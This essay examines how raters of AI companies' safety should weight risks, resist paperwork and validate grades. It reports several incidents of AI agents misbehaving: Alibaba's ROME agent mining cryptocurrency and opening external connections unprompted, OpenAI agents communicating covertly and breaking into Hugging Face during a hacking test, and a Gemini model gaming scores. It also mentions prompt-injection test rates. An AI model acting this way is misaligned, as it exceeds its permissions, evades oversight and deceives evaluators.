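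These figures support taking many kinds of risk seriously, but they are a poor source of exact weights. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85%. The risks probably overlap a lot, since one disaster could fall under several headings. People also tend to overestimate small probabilities in surveys. Finally, the experts estimated the risk from AI as a whole, while a rater needs to know how much risk one company adds.

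A rater who combined deaths and financial losses would also have to decide how much money a life is worth, and two existing sets of thresholds imply values that differ by a factor of 100. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* explains that "catastrophic" covers more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Treating the first two thresholds as equally bad values a life at $100,000. Treating xAI's own thresholds of 100 deaths or $1 billion the same way values a life at $10 million.

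Companies could help by publishing their own estimates, but none of the twelve in SaferAI's study publishes probability or severity scores for the risks it has identified. SaferAI suspects that some make such estimates privately but withhold them because the numbers would seem unserious. It uses an imagined conversation to show how omitting numbers hides disagreements about acceptable risk. One person objects that a set of safeguards leaves open a scenario with over a million deaths. The other puts the chance at about 5% and accepts it because doing nothing seems at least as risky. A 5% chance of a million deaths is 50,000 expected deaths, and someone has to state that figure before the two can usefully argue about it.

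SaferAI cites nuclear power as a precedent. Early estimates of the risk from reactors were poor, but producing them forced experts to publish their methods, and outside criticism then improved the estimates. AI companies' estimates might improve in the same way. Until they do, a rater who uses expected loss should show the weights under several assumptions, as in the pandemic example, instead of publishing one set as if it were a measurement.

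### Present harms and catastrophic risks

Much of the dispute over weights comes down to how harms that AI already causes compare with disasters that have not happened.

Those who want more weight on present harms can point to actual victims. The Future of Life Institute cites research finding that Grok, xAI's chatbot, created about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, around 23,000 of them depicting children. xAI first blamed users, then announced technical restrictions on the Grok account on X, but people could still make the images in the separate Grok app. Such episodes show what a company does when something goes wrong, which no safety framework can show. One of the index's reviewers called the usual focus of companies' risk testing "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)".

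The index may also understate present harms. The institute concedes that its benchmarks do not cover problems such as psychosis linked to chatbots, effects on education and environmental harm.

One argument for giving catastrophes more weight is that they are so large and some would be irreversible. Aviation became safer partly because investigators learned from crashes, but Stelling and colleagues point out that a global disaster might leave no chance to learn. Companies also face lawsuits and lost customers over everyday harms, but such pressures are weak for extreme risks. A company worth $10 billion can lose at most $10 billion from a disaster that costs the world $1 trillion, so its owners bear at most 1% of the damage. A rating may therefore do more good if it gives extreme risks more weight.

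But the victims of present harms are often not customers either. The children in Grok's images could not protect themselves by switching to another chatbot.

The choice of weights affects the index less than the intensity of this debate suggests. By letter grade, Anthropic is first or tied for first in every domain, so no weighting would put another company ahead of it. Weights matter more in the middle of the table. Alibaba Cloud has a C- in Current Harms and Meta has a D-, but Meta does as well or better in every other domain. Alibaba Cloud would overtake Meta if Current Harms made up more than about 40% of the total and the other domains shared the rest equally.

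Meta's low grade also shows how hard it is to decide what counts as an AI harm. One reviewer cited a New Mexico case in which a jury found Meta liable for misleading consumers about its platforms' safety and endangering children, leading to $375 million in penalties. Meta had asked the court to exclude any mention of AI chatbots, and the verdict concerned its platforms generally, so a rater who counts the case is partly grading Meta as a social media company.

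Some incidents are relevant to both sides of the dispute. While Alibaba was training an AI agent called ROME, the agent opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency, without being instructed to do either. A firewall detected this before the researchers noticed. The institute lists the incident under Current Harms, but it is also some of the best available evidence about loss of control.

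The index's criterion on military use is the hardest case. It covers how extensively a company supplies armed forces and what policies and safeguards it applies when it does. The institute argues that failures in war can kill people and that defence contracts may tempt companies to relax their rules.

Combining supply and safeguards in one criterion is a problem, because a rater can't mark a company down for supplying an army without taking a position on whether it should. Anthropic, Meta and Google describe their defence work as helping democracies defend themselves. Someone who agrees would grade only the safeguards, while a pacifist would fail every supplier. The evidence is also uneven, since some comes from official contracts and some from news reports that the companies dispute.

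According to the institute, the reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic. They criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its model Claude and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many children. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied that Claude was involved, and its chief executive said he did not know how the military had used it. Anthropic also refuses to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The reviewers did not explicitly weigh xAI's military work, although the institute describes xAI as committed to deploying AI for the military "without ideological constraints". A criterion that affects one company's grade but not its competitors' makes the comparison less fair, even if the criticism is justified.

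Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, sees a contradiction in that company, Anthropic, leading the rankings. This can happen because the overall score is an average. Current Harms is one sixth of the total, so even an F there would have lowered Anthropic's score only from 2.66 to about 2.2, which is still a C and above Google DeepMind's score. A reader who thinks complicity in a strike on a school should disqualify a company would want a minimum score on this criterion, because no ordinary weight would have that effect.

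### Should demands rise with exposure?

Exposure is how much harm a company's systems could do, given their capabilities, their users and the access they have. Companies already accept that exposure should affect their safeguards, as the if-then commitments in their frameworks show.

Raters who ignore exposure can mislead their readers. Suppose company A's models would add a 20% yearly risk of a major cyberattack without safeguards, and its safeguards stop 90% of the misuse. Company B has no safeguards, but its weaker models add only 0.5%. A deserves a much better grade for its safeguards, but its remaining risk is 2%, four times B's.

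This may explain how Anthropic can come first in the AI Safety Index and still alarm many experts. A company can handle risk better than its competitors yet create more risk than they do. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed a statement in November 2026 about the severe risks of Anthropic's AI development. Their account is not neutral, because the Center for AI Safety publishes their newsletter and also led the statement.

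Demanding the same safeguards from every company would be wasteful, because expensive filters achieve little if an unprotected model adds less risk than society tolerates. But a company shouldn't escape scrutiny just by claiming that its models are weak. Every company's models should be tested, and the more risk the tests show, the more safeguards a rating should require. Companies also need time to build safeguards, so a rater should look at the model a company plans to release next year as well as the one it sells now.

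#### Open-weight models

Mistral's objection to the index is partly valid here too, because a company cannot withdraw a model that people have downloaded or monitor how they use it. It would be unfair to mark the company down for lacking a usage monitor.

But the lack of monitoring makes the release riskier, so the company has to meet a stricter standard beforehand. If users can remove every safeguard, the model's risk without safeguards must be within the tolerance on the day of release. It should be well below the limit, because people will keep building better tools around the model for years. A rater should also give credit only for test results on the model with its safeguards removed.

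Openness alone is a poor guide to how a model behaves. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the security company Gray Swan tested how easily attackers could manipulate models by hiding instructions in content the models process. The attacks compromised an open model from Nvidia 94.3% of the time and Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time. But another closed Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, exploited loopholes in 62.8% of cases to get a good score without doing the task. A rater who only deducted points from open models would miss that problem.

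Ratings of companies also overlook some of the risk that open releases create. A reader of SaferAI's first ratings objected that the open-source community was a growing source of danger, and that one of the main risks from a company like Meta was how much it helped that community advance. Raters could count this help toward the releasing company's risk, though it is hard to estimate how much others will build on a model.

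#### Internal use

A model can do harm before its release. Employees may give it access to the company's code and computers, and the model ROME was still in training when it started mining cryptocurrency. If the requirements apply only from release, a company can run its most powerful systems for months without meeting any of them.

The Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to internal use, and that OpenAI's outside testers finished only after a period of broad use within the company. This disclosure makes OpenAI look worse than companies that said nothing. Raters should ask every company when it first put a model into broad internal use, and whether it had finished the relevant tests by then.

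#### Different national rules

American companies make many voluntary commitments, while Chinese companies respond more to government rules, including drafts not yet in force. The institute writes that it is unclear whether companies are more likely to follow voluntary commitments or government rules, so it leaves that judgement to its reviewers.

Chinese law places enforceable requirements on AI companies in some areas. Companies must assess the security of generative AI services before offering them to the public, and penalties can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 5% is $500 million, far more than the $1 million California can fine a company for breaking a safety framework. Chinese regulators also use formally voluntary technical standards to judge whether a company has complied.

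No binding national rule in China explicitly addresses frontier risks such as loss of control. The reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud some credit for the rules they operate under, but described leaving existential safety entirely to the government as "complete passivity".

How much credit a company deserves for obeying the law depends on what the rating is for. If it measures how well a risk is controlled, a legally required safeguard is worth as much as a voluntary one, provided that somebody enforces the law. But compliance is weak evidence of what a company would do without being forced, so it matters less in a rating of that. In both cases the level of protection should be the same everywhere, since an engineered virus or a cyberattack can cross borders. The evidence a rater accepts can reasonably vary by country, such as a regulator's security assessment in China and an independent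 audit in the United States.

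## How can a rating avoid rewarding paperwork?

Whatever weights a rater chooses, written policies are the easiest evidence to find, and they cost much less to produce than the practices they describe. If Larkmoor, the invented company from earlier, wants more points for handling emergencies, it can pay lawyers $30,000 to write an escalation procedure, or it can spend $2 million a year on night staff, drills, and fixing the problems the drills reveal. A rater who reads only the procedure gives the same points either way. Larkmoor would then earn about 67 times as many points per dollar by paying for the document, so even managers who aren't cynical have a reason to favour it.

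A company could reach SaferAI's "peer ceiling" of 54% by copying its competitors' best passages, without changing how it tests its models. Stelling and colleagues write that closing the gap between the typical company and this ceiling could make companies substantially safer, assuming that better frameworks go together with lower risk. That assumption becomes less plausible once companies write their frameworks for a grader rather than for their own use.

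### Goodhart's law and decoupling

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it to control something. For example, if a central bank limits one measure of the money supply, banks can move business into forms that the measure leaves out. "Goodhart's law" now means, more generally, that a measure becomes less informative when people have a reason to target it.

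The AI Safety Index may reward paperwork by giving companies credit for answering its survey. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that companies had little or no interest in the survey at first, and that the participation of more than half of them "shows that they care". It may show that, but a company that cared only about its grade would also answer.

In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt the formal structures outsiders expect, because this makes them look legitimate, and then keep those structures separate from daily work. They called this "decoupling". A school, for instance, may keep careful records of its teachers' qualifications while nobody checks what happens in lessons.

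Decoupling can happen without any rating. Larkmoor might write its framework to reassure investors and then ignore it, even if it has never heard of SaferAI. A rater can weaken the effect of Goodhart's law by making its criteria harder to predict, but this does nothing about decoupling unless the rater also looks at the company's work.

### Evidence from other industries

#### The Nimrod safety case

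On 2 September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had touched a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that had no automatic fire suppression. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

British regulations introduced in 2002 required a safety case for each type of military aircraft, to identify and deal with hazards that could cause a catastrophe. *Normalisation of deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes a review's finding that the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the work, a Ministry of Defence team finished it, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

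The executive summary reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* describes failures by all three. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and deliberately did not tell its customer how many. These included the fire hazard from the hot pipe, which the ministry's team later classed as "Tolerable" without reading BAE's reports carefully. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports. A widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years, underlay these failures.

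A rater with a checklist would have given the Nimrod excellent marks because it had a safety case, a numbered list of hazards, an independent adviser and a signature.

The inquiry examined 30 years of the aircraft's history, so it is strong evidence of how a safety case can fail, but not of how often, because the investigators started from a crash. Sujan et al. (2016) reviewed several industries and describe safety cases as an accepted way to demonstrate that risks are under control. But they cite studies suggesting a lack of evidence that safety cases work as a tool for regulators.

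*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a later speech, lists twelve common faults of military safety cases. Several could also affect AI companies' frameworks. Consultants made the documents long to justify their invoices and for the "thud factor". They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and they set out to argue that the equipment was safe instead of asking what could make it unsafe. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrod did not help write its safety case, and very few knew it existed.

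Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be short, written in-house with help from front-line staff, and renamed "risk cases". SaferAI's scale encourages longer documents, because a criterion scores 90% only for "comprehensive detail". A rater could counter this by asking a few engineers at the company what the framework requires of them. If they don't know, the company should get no credit for the document's length.

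#### Certificates for environmental management

ISO 14001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its effect on the environment. Aravind and Christmann (2011) compared the environmental performance of certified and uncertified facilities, and separated the certified ones by how well they had implemented the standard. Overall, certified facilities did not perform significantly better than uncertified ones. Neither did the low-quality implementers, which Ferron Vilchez (2016) describes as firms that had put little time or money into maintaining and updating their environmental management systems. Only the facilities that implemented the standard well did better than uncertified ones.

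A certificate can lose its value as a signal when many of its holders change nothing. In an invented example, 30 of 100 certified factories follow the standard carefully and pollute 20% less than uncertified ones, while the other 70 change nothing. Certified factories then pollute only 6% less on average, a gap that ordinary differences between factories could easily hide.

This is the best evidence here that decoupling affects results, because it compares many sites instead of examining one accident. But well-run facilities might follow standards carefully and also pollute less for other reasons. The result suggests that a rater may learn almost nothing, on average, from the existence of a safety framework, even if frameworks help the companies that use them seriously.

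#### Safety work and the safety of work

*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) distinguishes activities whose main purpose is managing safety, such as audits and risk assessments, from preventing injuries. It argues that organisations do much of this "safety work" to show others that they are doing enough. Because a workplace's safety is extremely hard to demonstrate, organisations offer evidence of safety work instead.

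Their paper proposes a theory and doesn't measure how much safety work is useless. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) offer some support for the theory in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*. The safety professionals they observed concentrated on administrative, social and demonstrative tasks and often could not explain what a task was for. In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, a talk to Australian workplace inspectors, Provan and Rae (2020) gave the example of a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product. They also said that some safety work makes a large difference, but that there is very little specific evidence of which work does.

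Raters can add to companies' useless paperwork. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) reports that construction companies found new safety requirements easy to add, especially after incidents, but difficult to remove. If a rating gains criteria with every edition, safety staff at AI companies could spend more of their time producing evidence for graders. Raters should be as willing to drop a criterion as to add one.

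### Have AI companies kept their promises?

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as red-teaming, the security of model weights, and research on risks to society. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria. A company gets a point only if its own public material, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the criterion required.

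The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first companies, came last with 13%. The security of model weights had the lowest average, about 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that cannot be right. If the other five companies had all matched the best score of two thirds, the average would still have been only 20.8%.)

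Companies usually did better on joining something than on showing what they had done:

| Criterion | Companies with the point | What earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 | Membership of a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute |
| The forum shares information on risks | 7 | Mostly membership of the Frontier Model Forum |
| Share information with the government | 2 | Agreements giving the US institute access to models |
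| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 | Safety checks before launch, and authority to block malicious users |
| Detect threats from insiders | 1 | A stated insider risk programme |

Some points required even less. Companies averaged 92% for labelling AI-generated images and audio, partly because those that make neither received full marks. The other eight averaged 84%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even when a company's other behaviour worked against it. For example, Meta's work with two child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

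These scores measure how well companies documented keeping their promises, but only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything. The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. MIT Technology Review had earlier asked the first seven signatories directly, and six replied. Its article, which Wang and colleagues discuss, found some progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on information sharing, which broadly agrees with the scores.

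Vague promises were a main reason the scoring was unreliable. It is hard to say, for example, what would prove that a company had broken a promise to "advance privacy". Two researchers scored all 480 items independently and agreed on 75.6% of them before the whole group settled the differences. Two people marking "yes" at random 53% of the time would agree on about half the items. Corrected for chance, the researchers' agreement was about 0.5, well below the usual minimum of 0.667.

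One promise in the Seoul commitments, to publish a safety framework, is much easier to check, and twelve of the twenty signatories kept it. Stelling and colleagues name six that did not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. But the signatories also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and SaferAI's low scores for risk tolerance show that the frameworks define it poorly. A rater who counted documents would record a success rate of 60%, but the rate would be much lower if the rater checked whether the documents do what the companies promised.

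#### xAI and Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, despite its promise to share evaluation results, and in August it dropped the draft thresholds that the model had exceeded.

In governance scores from the same July, published by the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI gave xAI 75% each for reporting its risks externally, naming an owner for each key risk, and having a culture in which staff can speak up. Anthropic got 25% for naming risk owners. A year later, reviewers for the institute's AI Safety Index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no procedure connecting breached thresholds to release decisions. xAI may have changed during that year, so this does not prove that the earlier scores were wrong, but the missing model card was already a warning at the time.

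xAI's score for external reporting should have depended on its next release. A rater can list the promises that a release will test, such as publishing a model card, and check them on the day. This costs very little, and it would have caught xAI without any access to the company.

### Is a withdrawn promise worse than none?

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy and weakened its commitment to pause development. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, February 2026). The Future of Life Institute's reviewers want Anthropic to reverse the change. They called the retreat by Anthropic and three other companies a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

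Ash, Birch and Cedar are three invented companies. Ash has never promised to pause. Birch promised to, then publicly withdrew the promise. Cedar also promised, left the promise in its framework, and released a dangerous model anyway.

Ash and Birch now offer the same protection, so a rater who scores only current commitments should give them the same grade. Birch has at least told the public its position, while readers of Cedar's policy still believe in a pause that the company will not carry out. Cedar should get the lowest grade of the three.

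It is harder to decide whether Birch should rank below Ash. If a rating doesn't penalize withdrawal, a company can collect points for a promise while its models are too weak for the promise to apply, then drop it once they are capable enough. For example, if a pause pledge earned four points in each edition, Birch could gain 20 points over five editions, withdraw the pledge, and lose only the four points for the next edition. But if the penalty for withdrawing were larger than Birch's total gain, a cautious company would do better to promise nothing, as Ash did.

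A rater could give Birch and Ash the same score for their current plans to pause, but give Birch less credit for its other untested promises. Birch has shown that its promises may not last, and there is no such evidence about Ash. The rater should deduct less if Birch explained the change and made it well before any model came near the threshold, and more if it withdrew the promise just before a launch. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat. Raters could require such a log for full marks.

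A company may also have a decent reason to withdraw a pledge, since pausing alone could put it at a disadvantage to less careful competitors. But Anthropic and its competitors could foresee this when they made their pledges. If a promise was worth keeping only while competitors kept theirs, the company should have said so at the start, and the promise should have earned fewer points.

A rating should also give a company's pledge less credit when other companies have weakened theirs. After four leading companies have weakened their pause pledges, a fifth is less likely to keep its new pledge when it is really tested, even if that company has never broken a promise.

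### How fines can reward vague wording

California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its framework. These fines encourage companies to keep their promises, but also to make promises that nobody can prove they broke. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

Larkmoor could write either of these sentences about its hacking tests:

- "We will complete our hacking tests at least 30 days before every release."
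- "We will conduct testing as appropriate."

If Larkmoor has a 10% chance of missing the 30-day deadline in a given year, and the state has an 80% chance of proving it, the expected fine is $80,000 (0.1 × 0.8 × $1 million). With the vague sentence, the expected fine is close to zero, so Larkmoor's lawyers will recommend that sentence even if the company's engineers intend to meet the deadline every time.

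A public finding that Larkmoor broke its own safety rules could cost it far more. SaferAI gives lower scores for discretionary wording, but this encourages a company to be specific only if it values the extra points more than the legal protection it gives up. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments can expose companies to liability, but argue that frameworks are supposed to make companies accountable.

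For each promise, raters could ask what event would show that the company had broken it. Larkmoor would break the first promise by launching a model 29 days after the tests, but no event would clearly break the second. Raters should give a promise like the second no more credit than they would give for making no promise at all.

Some promises are clear but depend on conditions that may never be met. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under identical and verifiable terms. Neither company defined what would trigger a pause or end it. Even if they had, a company could keep this promise for decades without ever pausing. A rater who thinks there is a 5% chance of such an agreement should value the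 promise at about 5% of an unconditional one. The companies may still deserve credit elsewhere in the rating if they work toward an agreement.

### Checking whether safeguards work

Auditors distinguish the design of a control from its operating effectiveness. A control is well designed if it would prevent the problem when used as intended, and it has operated effectively if it worked in practice over a given period. For Larkmoor's misuse filter, evidence of design includes a technical description and test results. Evidence of operating effectiveness includes six months of logs showing when the filter was running for each customer, who approved any exceptions, and what staff did about flagged requests. These logs would have shown that Larkmoor switched the filter off for a large customer.

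A rater needs evidence of both how well a safeguard works and how consistently it runs. A filter that stops 90% of misuse when it is on, but is off for 20% of requests, stops only 72% overall, and less if criminals learn where the gap is. Good logs can show that a filter is always on, but it is still useless if it catches nothing.

The main drawback of requiring evidence is the time it takes to collect. If a rater requires six months of evidence and a company replaces its safeguards every four months, no safeguard will ever qualify. The rater could track each safeguard's purpose across versions, so that the record continues when one filter replaces another. It could also give new companies provisional credit for design, which would expire if they could not show results by the following year.

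#### Sampling decisions

An auditor can examine records of real decisions to see whether a company follows its procedures. If Larkmoor made 50 release and safeguard decisions in a year and broke its own rules in five of them, a random sample of ten would include at least one violation about 69% of the time, and a sample of 20 about 93% of the time. But if Larkmoor broke the rules only once, a sample of ten would miss the violation 80% of the time. Auditors should therefore examine every major model release, since there are few of them, and sample the more routine decisions.

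The auditor has to choose the sample from a complete list, because a company that picks its own examples will pick good ones. This requires access that raters rarely have today. Sampling may also encourage managers to settle difficult questions in person and write up a tidy record afterwards. An auditor can reduce this problem by interviewing people who disagreed with a decision and comparing their accounts with the record.

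#### Unannounced checks

Haddon-Cave quotes a witness at an earlier British rail inquiry who complained that safety audits "tended to chase paper trails" instead of checking what happened in practice. Surprise visits are one answer, but Provan and Rae explain that they are often difficult. Crews that repair roadside water pipes move around, so even their own company has to phone the supervisor to find them, and the crew may be working differently by the time anyone arrives.

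Raters of AI companies have an advantage because they can test a public product at any hour without telling anyone. If a filter is off three days a month, one check on a random day has a 10% chance of finding it off, while twelve random checks spread over a year have about a 72% chance of finding it off at least once. Raters should use ordinary accounts, since a company could recognise a known tester and treat it differently.

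Checks on internal systems are much harder, because an auditor cannot inspect a company's model training unannounced, and surprise access to model weights could itself be a security risk. The company could agree in advance to a fixed number of checks a year without knowing the dates.

#### Rotating criteria

A rater could publish 60 criteria but thoroughly investigate only 15 in each edition, choosing them at random after companies have submitted their evidence. Companies would then have a reason to take all 60 seriously, and the rater could examine each of the 15 more closely.

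But a company's grade could fall just because the draw included its weak areas. Checking the same 15 criteria for every company makes the comparison within an edition fairer, though a company still benefits if the draw happens to include its strengths. To track trends over time, the rater would need to check a fixed core of criteria in every edition, and companies will concentrate on that core.

#### Penalties for broken promises

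If a promise earns three points and the rater discovers one broken promise in four, a company that never intends to keep it will lose points on average only if the penalty is more than 12 points. If better checks uncover three in four, a penalty above four points is enough. Raters who check more thoroughly can therefore use milder penalties, which are less likely to deter companies from making specific promises.

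Penalties also discourage honesty about failures. Provan describes field workers at another company who told him, "We will only ever report things that we can't hide." They expected any report to lead to criticism. A rating could have the same effect on AI companies unless it penalizes a failure less when the company reports it first. The penalty should also depend on the harm the failure could cause, since publishing a model card a week late is much less serious than never running the tests the card should describe.

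### Why documents still deserve some credit

Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" and recommended keeping them. He concluded that if BAE Systems, the ministry and QinetiQ had done theirs properly, they would have found the fire risk and XV230 would not have been lost. The safety case also made it much easier for him to show who had overlooked what. The hazard had a number, and the record showed that BAE left it open and that the ministry's team later called it tolerable.

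Because four AI companies had published their earlier pledges about pausing, critics could show that the companies had retreated from them. A company that writes nothing avoids this embarrassment. If raters gave no credit for documents, companies would have more reason to write nothing, and raters would lose much of their evidence about later failures.

Rae and Provan add that safety work can be necessary even when it prevents no injuries, because organisations need to make sense of safety and convince others that they are doing enough. This is a reason to tolerate some paperwork, but not to give a company a better grade for producing more.

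A rating could therefore give a modest share of the points on each criterion for a clear, specific framework and the rest for evidence that the company follows it. If the document is worth a quarter of the points, Larkmoor would get at most that quarter for writing its $30,000 escalation procedure and would have to run the drills to earn more.

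## How would we know whether a rating is right?

A rating that requires evidence of practice is harder to game, but it could still be wrong about which companies are safer. The direct test is to compare grades with what happens afterwards, as credit raters have done for decades. The rating works if companies with good grades go on to cause less harm than companies with bad grades.

### How credit raters check their grades

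S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025) groups companies by the grade they held at the start of each year since 1981, and counts how many in each group defaulted on their debts within the year:

| Grade | Average yearly default rate, 1981–2024 | Worst year |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| AA | 0.02% | 0.38% |
| A | 0.05% | 0.38% |
| BBB | 0.14% | 0.99% |
| BB | 0.56% | 4.24% |
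| B | 2.93% | 13.84% |
| CCC/C | 26.12% | 49.46% |

The average default rate rises with every step down the scale, so the grades have put companies in the right order. S&P summarises this with the Gini ratio. It is the probability that a randomly chosen company that defaulted had a lower grade than a randomly chosen company that did not, minus the probability that it had a higher one. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and random grades score about 0%. S&P's grades have averaged 82.9% over one year and 69.2% over seven years.

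KBRA (2026), another rating agency, found the same pattern in its own ratings from 2011 to 2025. The ten-year default rate for ratings below investment grade was nearly 18 times the rate for investment-grade ratings.

The order of the grades is more stable than the default rate of each grade. Among companies rated B, 0.25% defaulted in 2007 and 10.87% in 2009, so a B does not stand for a fixed probability. The total number of defaults also changes a lot. S&P Global's *Defaults Down, Credit Quality Up* reports that defaults fell by 19% worldwide in 2025.

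A good record with one kind of borrower may also not carry over to another. S&P Global puts the five-year default rate at 0.34% for companies rated AAA, but at 3.49%, about ten times as high, for AAA structured finance (securities backed by pools of loans). An AI rating that predicted everyday harms well could similarly be misleading about catastrophes.

Even the number of defaults depends on how an agency defines a default. Nearly 60% of the 145 defaults in 2024 were distressed exchanges, in which a struggling borrower gives its lenders materially less than it first promised. An agency that left these out would have counted only 59 defaults. AI raters have no agreed definition of an incident.

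### Why the test fails for catastrophes

S&P can run this check because it rates so many companies. In 2024, 130 of the companies it had rated at the start of the year defaulted, a rate of 1.91%, which implies about 6,800 rated companies. The AI Safety Index covers nine, and none has yet caused a catastrophe.

Suppose a company's chance of causing a catastrophe is r each year. The chance of seeing none in n company-years is (1 − r)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that r is below 1%, the clean record has to be so long that a rate of 1% would produce it no more than 5% of the time:

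0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That makes 299 company-years without a catastrophe. Nine companies would need about 33 years to accumulate that many, while the companies S&P rates accumulate them in 16 days. A single catastrophe during that period would raise the requirement to 473 company-years. If society tolerates only a 0.1% chance per company per year, the requirement is 2,995 company-years without a catastrophe, or about 333 years for nine companies.

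All this would only show that the industry as a whole was safe enough. Checking the grades requires more data, because the rater has to compare well-graded companies with badly graded ones. A rater would need about 280 company-years in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a yearly rate of 1% from one of 5% at the usual significance level.

The calculation also assumes that outcomes at different companies are independent. Credit defaults, for example, can cluster. No company with an investment-grade rating defaulted in 2006 or 2007, but 14 did in 2008. AI companies train their models in similar ways and rely on some of the same outside software, so a flaw at one may well exist at the others. If outcomes at the nine companies had a correlation of 0.5 within each year, a standard correction would reduce nine company-years to the equivalent of 1.8 independent ones, and the 33 years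 would become 166.

The rate also isn't constant, because companies keep replacing their models with more capable ones. Suppose a company's yearly risk of a catastrophe starts at 0.1% and doubles every year. The company has a 97% chance of avoiding one for the first five years, but its risk in the sixth year is 3.2%. Those five years would mostly be evidence about models that the company no longer uses.

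### The 2026 incidents

Less severe failures happen more often, and 2026 provided some serious ones. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of hacking skill. The following dates come mostly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note for other agents on a shared internal system |
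| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission; an OpenAI team notices such activity in late May |
| 3 June | The Future of Life Institute stops collecting evidence for its index |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, and later resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the intrusion |
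| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags suspicious activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that agents had been using the shared system to communicate.

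In other incidents disclosed in 2026, agents from Anthropic, Google and Meta reached outside systems without authorisation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that METR has documented dozens of cases across all the major AI companies in which agents violated the intentions of developers or users.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta hold the top four places in the Summer 2026 index. If reaching an outside system without authorisation counted as a default, these four would be the defaulters, and the index would have a Gini ratio of −100% because every defaulter would score higher than every other company. Counting Alibaba's ROME agent, which opened a connection to an outside computer, changes the figure only to −90%. A credit agency with this result would be in serious trouble, but for AI companies there are at least three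 possible explanations.

#### Did the index miss something?

The July break-in happened too late for the index to cover. OpenAI's agents had reached the internet before the institute stopped collecting evidence, but OpenAI had not told the public.

The criteria also had a gap that a later closing date would not have fixed. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first in Risk Assessment, largely for its broad set of evaluations and its work with outside testers. None of the criteria in that domain covers whether a company can run its tests safely, and OpenAI's agents escaped during the kind of test that earns points there.

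The reviewers did raise closely related concerns elsewhere. They advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use, and gave it a D+ in Existential Safety, where one criterion covers internal monitoring and control. These warnings had little effect on the total grade because it averages six domains. A C also doesn't mean that a company can contain its agents, so the incident contradicts the index's ranking more than its absolute grades.

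#### Do these companies simply have more exposure?

An agent that can't find security flaws can't break into Hugging Face, no matter how careless its developer is. Companies that have stronger models or run more tests have more chances to fail.

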